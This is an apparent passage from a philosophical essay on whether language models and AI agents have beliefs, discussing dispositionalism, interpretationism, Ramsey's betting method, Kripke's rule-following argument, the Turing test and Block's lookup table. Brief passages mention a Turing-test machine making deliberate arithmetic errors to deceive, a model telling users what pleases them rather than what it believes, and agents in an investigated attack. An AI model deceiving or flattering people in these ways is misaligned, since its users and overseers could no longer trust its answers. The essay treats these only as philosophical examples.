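Suppose that the museum agent wants only to get the user into the museum. Sunday tickets would achieve this whether or not the museum opens on Mondays, so buying them is no evidence of whether the agent believes it does. Now suppose that the agent also wants to save her money and that Sunday tickets cost twice as much as Monday tickets. Buying for Sunday would waste money if the museum were open on Mondays, so if the agent is consistently willing to pay the higher price, this fits the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays much better than the belief that it is open. Because belief and desire are each defined partly in terms of the other, we have to attribute them together, and more than one combination may fit the same conduct.

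The formula works poorly for mathematical beliefs. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it could not have been false, so adding it to someone's other beliefs rules out no possible circumstances. Anyone who acts suitably given her other beliefs therefore counts as believing the conjecture, even if she has never heard of it. Stalnaker replied that what we call ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance of what mathematical sentences express. Wittgenstein suggested looking at what such a belief leads someone to do, such as search for a proof, and this seems a better guide to what a mathematician or a theorem-proving model believes.

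### Believers in a simulated town

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the formula to language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a short written biography that includes its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around, a program records its observations in a file called the memory stream. A language model scores the entries for importance, picks out those relevant to the present situation, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent, whose biography included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit their answers.

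Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of holding a party, little would unify the agent's many conversations. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to every viable theory that explains belief in terms of behaviour and links to other mental states, without requiring experience. Their best candidate for an agent's belief that *P* is a sentence in its memory stream with the content *P*.

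This last proposal is too simple for a dispositionalist. A sentence that the program never retrieves does not affect what the agent does, so it is no more a belief than a note someone wrote and lost. The agent also acts on information that comes from the underlying model rather than the file, such as what people normally do at parties. It would be better to say that the agent believes whatever the file, the program and the model together dispose it to act on. The example still supports their general claim, because the agent's behaviour has a purpose and adjusts to what the agent learns.

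### Whether belief needs experience

Some dispositionalists include more than behaviour in the pattern. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, distinguishes three kinds of disposition. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will refuse to wear them (a behavioural disposition), think less of a friend's taste for wearing them (a cognitive one), and feel revolted when she sees them (a phenomenal one, meaning a disposition to have a conscious experience). Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists simply in being disposed to act, think and feel in outgoing ways.

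Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because it holds that facts about belief depend entirely on this surface, and not on neurons or low-level architecture. One of his arguments concerns two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason alike about dungarees but have quite different internal structures. Suppose we said that Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and we would use it for new acquaintances, whose internal structures we don't know. Schwitzgebel thinks this common feature is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe". A deep theorist could answer that a word for any clear, drinkable liquid would also be useful, but "water" does not mean that.

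Including experience among the dispositions revives the objection that machines cannot feel convinced of anything, which Wittgenstein's example of the man on the chair seemed to answer. The man felt no conviction as he sat down, but he was disposed to feel alarm if the chair wobbled. A system incapable of experience has no such disposition, so for Schwitzgebel it could be at best an in-between case of a believer.

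Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel appeals instead to why we care what people believe. We want to know what a friend silently thinks and feels about our new boyfriend's clothes, as well as what she will say. This is persuasive for beliefs about clothes but much less so for beliefs about opening hours. Someone who asks whether a travel agent believes that the museum is closed on Mondays does not want to know how the agent would feel on finding it open.

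Schwitzgebel does not expect agreement about machine consciousness soon, so he introduces "belief*", which requires the behavioural dispositions, and cognitive ones explained in terms of behaviour, but not experience. He imagines a nursing robot that knows which drawer holds the pills. If someone secretly moves them, the robot will still roll to the old drawer, and may ask who took them. We would naturally say it believes the pills are there, and he predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. Schwitzgebel's prediction is about how the meaning of "believe" may change, so it would not show that such robots have beliefs in today's sense.

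### Davidson's interpreter

Interpretationism starts from a person trying to understand someone else. The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. She notices that one of them, Kurt, assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. She could suppose that the words mean "it is raining" and that he believes it, or that they mean "the sun is shining" and that he is wrong every time. What he means and what he believes depend on each other, so she must, as Davidson puts it, "deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". She can do so only by assuming that Kurt is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson called this the principle of charity, and he thought that someone for whom the assumption failed entirely would have no beliefs.

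It follows that beliefs come in large groups. In Norman Malcolm's example, a dog chasing a cat barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a nearby maple. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asks how the dog could believe anything about an oak without many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow and need soil.

Davidson also argued that having any belief requires the concept of error, which means grasping the contrast between what one takes to be so and what is so. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson argued that only creatures who interpret each other's speech can grasp this contrast. Wittgenstein was less demanding, and let the conditions for belief vary with what the belief is about. In the *Philosophy of Psychology*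 fragment, he says that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks only whether it could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow.

Unlike the dog, language models can produce any number of connected sentences about trees, but it is less clear whether they grasp error. Suzgun and colleagues found that models had difficulty with users' false beliefs, and this matters more on Davidson's view because he thought that belief requires the concept of belief. If the museum agent read a new notice, wrote that it had been mistaken about Mondays and withdrew its earlier advice, it would at least behave like someone who has that concept.

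But Davidson did not think conduct alone was enough. In a 1987 essay he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact double of him. The double would talk and act just as he did, but Davidson denied that it had thoughts, because it had never learned words in connection with things. A language model does have a history that connects its words to things such as museums, though mostly through what people wrote.

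### Dennett and the thermostat

Daniel Dennett, who had been Ryle's student, made prediction the test of belief. As Frankish explains, Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as intended. We can also take the intentional stance, where we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and then predict that it will act rationally. If an animal is thirsty and has seen a pool, we expect it to go to the pool, unless we think it has also seen a predator there. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy".

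The thermostat is the hard case because we can predict its behaviour by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder and so turns on the boiler. Dennett replies that we should take the intentional stance only where it lets us predict what we can't feasibly predict from the other stances, and we can predict a thermostat perfectly well from the design stance. He also warns against attributing more content than the predictions need. A thermostat can't tell rooms from tanks, or heat from anything else that moves its switch, so at most it believes that something has too much of some property. Dennett allows even this much because he sees no principled line between real believers and things we merely find convenient to treat as believers.

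This makes it sound as if belief depended on the interpreter's convenience. Dennett's answer, in *Real Patterns* (1991), was that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the details. Suppose that a picture has 900 dots, each black or white, so that listing them takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of stripes in which a proportion *r* of the dots have flipped at random, we can describe the stripes briefly and then list the exceptions. The exceptions take about 900*H*(*r*) bits, where

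*H*(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*).

With 1% of the dots flipped, this is about 73 bits. With 25% flipped, it is about 730, so describing the stripes still saves some bits. At 50% it saves none, and the pattern has gone. Similarly, "it believes that the museum is closed on Mondays" may summarise hundreds of an agent's choices despite some lapses, and an observer who missed that pattern would miss something about the agent.

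Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked it whether and where the novelist Balzac had married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said no and named Berdychiv again. Someone using the design stance can predict only that a chatbot will reply appropriately. Predicting these particular replies requires treating ChatGPT as having understood the question and as believing something about where the wedding took place.

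Interpretationism is a stronger claim than anything in Wittgenstein's remarks on criteria. On Wittgenstein's account, almost any kind of further fact might defeat the support that a criterion gives for attributing a belief. A strict interpretationist would allow only facts that bear on how well the attribution explains and predicts behaviour. Dennett also holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, even if most speakers would hesitate to use the word.

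### New names for new things

The best-developed interpretationist case about language models begins by trying to explain how their text has meaning without attributing beliefs to them. Some researchers regard these models as cultural technologies that, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view "bibliotechnism" and first defend it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare still refers to him because its words trace back to an author who meant him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning this way, if a model takes its words from human text and reliably preserves whatever makes such text intelligible.

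Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem about new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it couldn't have inherited that reference from the training text. In a stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something, so these cases are puzzling only if the model lacks intentions.

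A bibliotechnist could look for the intention in a person instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's replies, the model's creators, the user and the reader, and find a problem with each. For example, the user's intention can't be essential, because a random process could have produced the same prompt. It is also not enough that a reader could learn something from the words. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be saying anything.

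Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the invented names mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald grant that one could say this and have some sympathy with it, so they claim only that the names are some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions.

They add a more general argument from interpretationism. In their account, a good explanation of behaviour predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but doesn't predict when it will fall. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it. With a language model, the full explanation in terms of weights is accurate but too complex to use. If we instead attribute beliefs to a model that has been told Lu is a professor of French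 history, we can predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. If it then invents a job for her at Harvard, we can still predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If it gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, the hypothesis that it has beliefs would fail.

### Are the dispositions steady enough?

On both theories, then, whether a model believes something depends on how stable its behaviour is. On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe* something a language model should consistently say so when asked, rely on it where it matters to another answer, rarely deny it or claim not to know, usually draw the obvious conclusions from it, and keep doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron's atomic number as 27 and then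 as 26, and finally answered cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they might for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Because those models are now well out of date, his test is more useful than his result.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat what a model represents and what it is disposed to do as separate questions. They argue from studies of model internals that language models have robust representations of the world, but they find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. Some of that evidence comes from a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, in which models played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The older of two versions of ChatGPT offered more as proposer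 if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version did not change its offers, but as responder it asked for less if it had already played the proposer. These changes suggest that the models took account of the other player's position. But the earlier round could also simply have shifted the later numbers, which would be a sign of instability.

Coding agents are better evidence, since they break a task into parts, write and test programs, and try again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for doubt: users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agents' tendencies come from training and instructions that may not add up to one coherent set of desires. The first two seem to be weak objections to belief. A travel agent also works towards goals that her clients set, and a belief that lasts for only one conversation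 is still a belief. Developers can also give an agent files that persist, as in Smallville.

The third doubt is more serious, because small changes in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session may contain a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits the idea that the believer is the running conversation. Alternatively, one stable agent may want to please whoever is asking, and so say things it does not believe. This second reply still allows the model to have beliefs, but if what it says can differ from what it believes, we need some other behaviour to tell us what it believes.

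### A presumption in favour of belief

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing beliefs to models, and their argument resembles the defeasible reading of criteria. They think ordinary people's readiness to attribute mental states to chatbots gives some reason to do so, though other facts could defeat that reason, and they examine two kinds of fact that might.

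A model may fail at tasks closely related to those it does well. A tutor who finds that a good student scores no better than chance on other teachers' arithmetic tests would rightly suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But a failure can have another cause. Models miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, not letter by letter. People also fail in patterned ways. For example, they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who built it.

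The other kind of fact concerns how the model came to behave as it does. An account of its training removes the case for belief only if it is a rival to the explanation by belief and a better one. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this is rarely so. "It predicts the next token" is true of every answer a model gives, so we can't use it to work out which answer to expect. They are more cautious about consciousness, because training on human descriptions of experience plausibly does fully explain why a model says that it has experiences. This difference makes sense if belief is largely a matter of what a state does. The agent still has its disposition to plan around Monday closing even if we can explain how training produced it.

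Their appeal to popular usage is weaker, since many people could be making the same mistake or speaking loosely. They also have to say which kind of belief they mean. As an example of an undemanding account, they give Jerry Fodor's, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right causes and effects. They call such a state an "F-belief" and regard it as genuinely mental even if human belief involves more. But behaviour could only be evidence of an F-belief, whereas belief* consists mostly in behaviour, so someone who accepts that a model has belief* may still reasonably ask whether it has F-beliefs.

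### The norms of belief

Other philosophers deny that any amount of steady behaviour would be enough for belief, because they hold that belief is subject to norms. A false belief is incorrect in a way that a false supposition is not, and many think this is part of what makes something a belief. Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three positions. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norms. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm of belief only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists hold that the norm has more force. She argues that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs on either of the last two positions.

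Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, rejects the starting point of this argument. He accepts that some prescriptions about what to believe are sound, but thinks they all come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. On this view, a doctor ought to have accurate beliefs about doses because mistakes would harm her patients, not because beliefs as such ought to be accurate.

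For those who accept norms of belief, the argument depends on what it takes to be subject to one. If it only takes having a state that others can assess as correct or incorrect, the museum agent qualifies, but so does a printed timetable. A requirement to recognise an obligation and feel bound by it may well exclude the agent, but it also excludes dogs and small children. The argument needs an intermediate requirement that small children meet and models do not.

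Grace Helton has proposed a requirement of roughly this kind, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. She argues that anyone who believes something ought to give it up in the face of strong contrary evidence. Since nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do, a believer must be able to change her mind. This seems to be a problem for language models, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can respond to evidence within a conversation. If the user pastes in the museum's new notice and the agent changes its plans, it meets Helton's requirement. Her argument would then count against attributing the belief to the fixed network, but not against attributing it to the running conversation.

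### Explaining agents by what they want to know

People who have to explain what AI agents did already rely on the intentional stance. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by AI agents in the summer of 2026, it explained their conduct mainly by what they were trying to find out. An agent that is trying to find something out wants to know it and believes that some course of action is a way to learn it. Anyone who means such an explanation literally is therefore attributing beliefs as well as aims to the agents.

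An engineer who says that a thermostat wants the room warmer is speaking loosely, since she can describe the switch and the boiler instead and predict just as much. Investigators who attribute an aim to large agents could say that they speak loosely too, but they usually have no such alternative description. Their explanation also commits them to claims that could turn out false, for example that the agents would have behaved differently if they had already had the information. It does not commit them to saying that the agents felt curious, or that a sentence stating the aim was stored in the network.

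If the explanation is good enough, an interpretationist will see no further question about whether the agents really had the beliefs, while a deep theorist will treat it as a hypothesis about internal states that still needs checking. Both have to ask whether a different aim, combined with different beliefs, would explain the same logs equally well.

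## Why behaviour may fail to settle what is believed

Rival explanations can fit the same record of a system's behaviour for several reasons, which philosophers often treat as a single problem called underdetermination. An agent's behaviour depends on its desires as well as its beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs can act the same way if their desires also differ suitably. Any record of behaviour is also finite, and many general beliefs fit a finite record. Finally, two systems might behave alike in every possible situation even though one of them works in a way that seems to rule out belief. These objections challenge different claims about belief, and a reply to one often doesn't answer another.

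### Belief shows in action only together with desire

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published the objection about desire in 1957. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), illustrates it with a man who wants an ice cream cone. A behaviourist might say that wanting one consists in being disposed to grasp a cone when somebody offers it. But the man will grasp it only if he knows what it is, doesn't suspect that it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, and doesn't believe that taking it would leave him owing a favour he'd rather avoid. So an account of what he wants has to mention what he believes.

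An account of belief has to mention desire, because what people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Someone who believes the ice is thin may still skate on it if they hope to fall through. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market because he wanted to do penance. Behaviourists promised to explain words for mental states in terms of behaviour alone, but each explanation uses another such word.

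The difficulty is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that the museum visit is booked for Monday and that the agent can move it to another day for a fee of *c* euros. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that the museum is shut on Monday, and let *L* be how bad it thinks it would be, in euros, for the user to arrive and find it shut. If the agent leaves the booking alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so it should move the visit when

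*p* × *L* > *c*.

An observer repeats the case with many different fees and finds that the agent pays any fee below 9 euros and refuses any fee above that. She learns that *p* × *L* = 9. An agent with *p* = 0.9 and *L* = 10 and an agent with *p* = 0.225 and *L* = 40 would both behave this way. The first is fairly sure that the museum is shut and thinks a wasted trip would be a nuisance, while the second thinks the museum is probably open but that a wasted trip would be a disaster. Trying more fees won't tell them apart, because the fee at which each agent stops paying depends only on the product. The observer can rule out only values of *L* below 9, since *p* can't be more than 1.

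A bet with a known stake does tell the two agents apart. The observer offers a voucher that pays 10 euros if the museum is shut on Monday and nothing if it is open. The voucher is worth 10*p* euros to an agent, so the first will pay up to 9 euros for it and the second only up to 2.25. Once she knows *p*, she can use the equation from the fees to find *L*, by dividing 9 by *p*.

This is a version of the betting method in Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931). It assumes that a euro is worth as much to the agent if the museum is shut as if it is open. That could be false, since a user stranded outside a shut museum may need money for a taxi. If the second agent valued a euro twice as much in that case, it would pay up to about 3.67 euros for the voucher, and the observer would put the agent's confidence at 0.37 when it was 0.225. To pay as much as the first agent, it would have to value a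 euro 31 times as much if the museum was shut. The method also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes betting itself. An assistant trained never to gamble with a user's money might refuse every voucher, and this would not show that it was certain the museum was open.

Ramsey knew that people's attitudes to money and gambling distort bets, and he looked for a starting point that did not depend on money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* set out how he found one. Take a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Suppose that the agent prefers a front-row seat for the user to a back-row one, but does not mind whether heads brings the front row and tails the back row, or the other way round. If *b* is its degree of belief in heads and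 *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the two seats, then

*b* *u*₁ + (1 − *b*) *u*₂ = *b* *u*₂ + (1 − *b*) *u*₁.

This simplifies to (2*b* − 1)(*u*₁ − *u*₂) = 0. Since the seats differ in value, *b* must be one half. The observer can now use the coin to compare how much the agent values other outcomes, then use those values to measure the agent's confidence about the museum.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses what it expects to be best. Ramsey's original essay treats that assumption as a rough psychological theory of how people act. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaces this with a reading on which the laws of probability are a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. On the later reading, it is less natural to think that the voucher detects a quantity that was already there. The observer fits a theory to the agent's choices as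 a whole, and *p* is part of the theory that fits.

The objection refutes the simplest constitutive claim, that each belief consists in its own set of behavioural dispositions. It does not refute definitions like Stalnaker's, which tie belief and desire to conduct as a pair, and interpretationists such as Davidson accept that more than one pair may always fit the behaviour. Behaviour can also still be evidence of belief, since the second kind of test the observer needed was itself a test of behaviour. The criterial claim still holds too, because people learn to use "believes" together with "wants", and an unusual desire is a familiar defeater. If the user had told the agent that missing the museum would ruin her trip, its willingness to pay 9 euros would no longer be a good reason to say it believed the museum was shut.

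### One record, many rules

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines that someone teaches him to square numbers, writes down 1, 2, 3, 4, and asks him to square them. He writes 1, 4, 9, 16. This accords with the rule of squaring, *n*², but he points out that it accords with any number of other rules too. One of them is

*n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4).

The added product is zero for each of the first four numbers, so the two rules agree on them. For 5, the first gives 25 and the second gives 49. Multiplying the added product by 2, 3 or any other number gives another rule that fits. Even if he had written out 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and so on, those calculations would also fit many rules.

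Wittgenstein distinguishes a process that merely accords with a rule from one that involves the rule. If he had written down the algebraic formula for squaring and worked from it, that rule would have been involved in a way no other rule was, because its expression would have been part of the calculation. It makes no difference whether the formula is in someone's head or on paper. Similarly, when a chess player looks up each piece in a table of permitted moves, the rules are involved in the play. A player who learned from the table but no longer consults it is only playing in accordance with them.

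Suppose the museum agent has planned around twenty ordinary Mondays. Its bookings fit the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays. They also fit the belief that it is closed on Mondays except public holidays, as many museums are, and the odd belief that it is closed on Mondays until 2030. If the agent looked up the sentence "closed on Mondays" each time and planned from it, that is a better reason to attribute the first belief than the bookings alone. But the agent still has to apply the sentence, and it could do so in more than one way, for example by including or excluding Easter Monday.

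Wittgenstein takes up this problem in the *Investigations*. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2, and does so correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the rule to him is useless, because he thinks he is following it.

Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on these passages in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57, and that he now answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he had always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits his past meaning is 5. The sceptic asks what fact about him shows that he meant plus. His past sums can't show this, because they fit both meanings. An instruction he gave himself,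 such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't settle the matter either, because by "count" he might have meant something equally strange.

The obvious reply is that he was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means addition by "plus", even though they get some sums wrong. We can use a person's dispositions to predict what they will answer, but the sceptic asked what they ought to answer to keep to what they meant.

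Kripke extends the argument to machines. He argues that a calculator's mechanism doesn't settle which function it computes, because real machines wear out and break down. To say which outputs are faults, we have to know what the machine was supposed to do, and for a calculator we ask its designer. If the argument is sound, the agent's weights don't settle what it believes about Easter Monday any more than its bookings do, so the argument is a poor reason for preferring a network's internals to its behaviour.

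According to Kripke, Wittgenstein agrees with the sceptic that no fact about an individual determines what he means by a word, and he explains our talk of meaning in another way. A community says that someone means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs often enough, and it accepts him as someone who can be trusted to add. Saying this of a person considered entirely alone would have no use. Kripke presented this as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and he did not claim that Wittgenstein would have put it that way.

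Critics including Baker, Hacker and McDowell objected that Kripke overlooked what follows the paradox in §201. Wittgenstein states there that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made to accord with the rule. But he immediately says that this rests on a misunderstanding. We gave one interpretation of the rule after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of the next. He says this shows that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that we see it in what people call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. In §202 he concludes that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it.

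The reply from practice works well against the suggestion that the agent believes only that the museum is closed on Mondays until 2030. The agent used ordinary English words, and notices about opening hours have a settled use. If it booked a Monday visit in 2031 with no new information, we would say it had made a mistake, not that it had held a peculiar belief all along. Easter Monday is different, because competent speakers disagree about whether "closed on Mondays" covers it. The observer can ask the agent, or see what it books. But if the agent has never had to consider the matter, there may be no answer to what it believed, just as there is often none for a traveller who has glanced at a notice.

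If behaviour is treated as evidence of belief, the multiplicity of rules that fit it is an ordinary problem. Infinitely many curves pass through twenty observed positions of a planet, but astronomers can still predict its next position by preferring simple hypotheses and testing them on new observations. Kripke's argument is a more serious problem for the constitutive claim, because a dispositionalist has to say which of an agent's dispositions express what it believes and which are errors, and cannot do so just by listing more dispositions. The criterial claim withstands the argument best. If our shared use of "closed on Mondays" sets the standard for using those words correctly, the same practice can make planning around Mondays a good reason to attribute that belief rather than one of its strange rivals. This reply depends on whether our standards apply to the agent's words, which someone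 might deny if the agent takes no part in the practice.

### Turing's test

Unlike doubts about desires and rules, which concern what an agent believes, doubts about how the agent works can concern whether it believes anything. Most discussions of this start from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper begins with the question "Can machines think?", but Turing refuses to answer it by surveying how people normally use the words, because that would turn the question into a Gallup poll. His objection to counting how people talk is fair, but a poll would not reveal use in Wittgenstein's sense.

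Turing replaces the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Machines have now done better than that. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

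Turing best defends his test with an imagined oral examination about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". Turing thought that anyone who accepted this method for people but rejected it for machines would be pushed towards the view that each of us can know only that we ourselves think.

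The imitation game is much less useful for finding out about a particular belief, because a good player has to deceive. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the article he says that a machine in the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. Such a machine might well answer 105621 while believing that the sum was 105721.

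According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people use the term "Turing test" both for a source of evidence that something thinks and for a purely behavioural condition supposed to be logically sufficient for thinking. Turing seems to have wanted only a source of evidence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said his question was not the same as whether machines think, but near enough for the purposes of the discussion. The best-known counterexamples target the claim that meeting a behavioural condition is logically sufficient for thinking.

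### Belief without behaviour

Putnam (1965) argued in *Brains and Behavior* that mental states could exist without the usual behaviour. He imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They feel pain and dislike it, and will admit to it in a pleasant, even voice. Their untrained children would still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing their parents' ideals. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that this would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that if this story is consistent, the fact that someone is in pain does not entail any statement about behaviour, not even one qualified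 by "normally" or "probably".

Putnam thinks that behaviourists confuse a cause with its effects. Before doctors knew what caused polio, they identified it by its symptoms. When they discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam argues that "polio" had always meant whatever disease normally caused the symptoms, so the word's meaning had not changed. He therefore thinks the doctors discovered what the disease was, whereas Wittgenstein thought that doctors redefine a disease in such cases. Chihara and Fodor take a view like Putnam's about dreaming. Putnam treats "pain" in a similar way, as a word for what normally causes wincing and complaining.

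A dispositionalist can reply that the super-spartans are still disposed to cry out but their ideals prevent it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break when someone drops the box. Putnam imagines converting a super-spartan to our way of life. The convert then winces like anyone else and reports that his pains are no worse than before. The story therefore mostly repeats the point that conduct depends on everything a person believes and wants.

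In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines the weather watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, hopes and beliefs, but their bodies can't produce any behaviour, and they have no disposition to behave in any way. A weather watcher may believe that it is about to rain and be disappointed when the clouds pass. If such creatures are possible, belief can't consist in dispositions to behave. Schwitzgebel's broader dispositionalism can still count them as believers, because it includes dispositions to feel and to think.

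A follower of Wittgenstein might doubt whether anything makes a weather watcher's thought a thought about rain. But the weather watcher is better placed than the man with the private diary, because rain either falls on it or doesn't, and its expectations can be wrong. The follower might also object that nobody could ever have a reason to attribute beliefs to such a creature. Putnam had already answered this sort of argument, saying that it confuses what is needed for us to talk about pain as we do with what is needed for there to be any pain. The criterial claim is about the word "believes", so it can allow for believers to whom nobody could apply the word.

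These cases also have limited bearing on AI, because they show at most that something can believe without behaving like a believer. The museum agent does behave like a believer, and we want to know whether that is enough for it to believe anything.

### The lookup table

Block notes that the traditional objections to behaviourism leave this question open. Someone who is not in pain could pretend perfectly that they are, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. He therefore considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and describes a machine that has this capacity but, he claims, is not intelligent.

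Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers takes every conversation that two people could type in an hour and picks out those in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store these on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in this way. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He adds that the same method would work for a robot, since a robot could have a finite range of inputs.

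The table would be enormous. A language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 possible tokens and only 100 places, which is less than a long paragraph, the number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most of the strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, a memorizing machine would still have to store 10¹⁷⁰ of them, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block estimated that an hour of conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, used the laws of physics to calculate how long a test such a machine could pass. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as no more than a few seconds.

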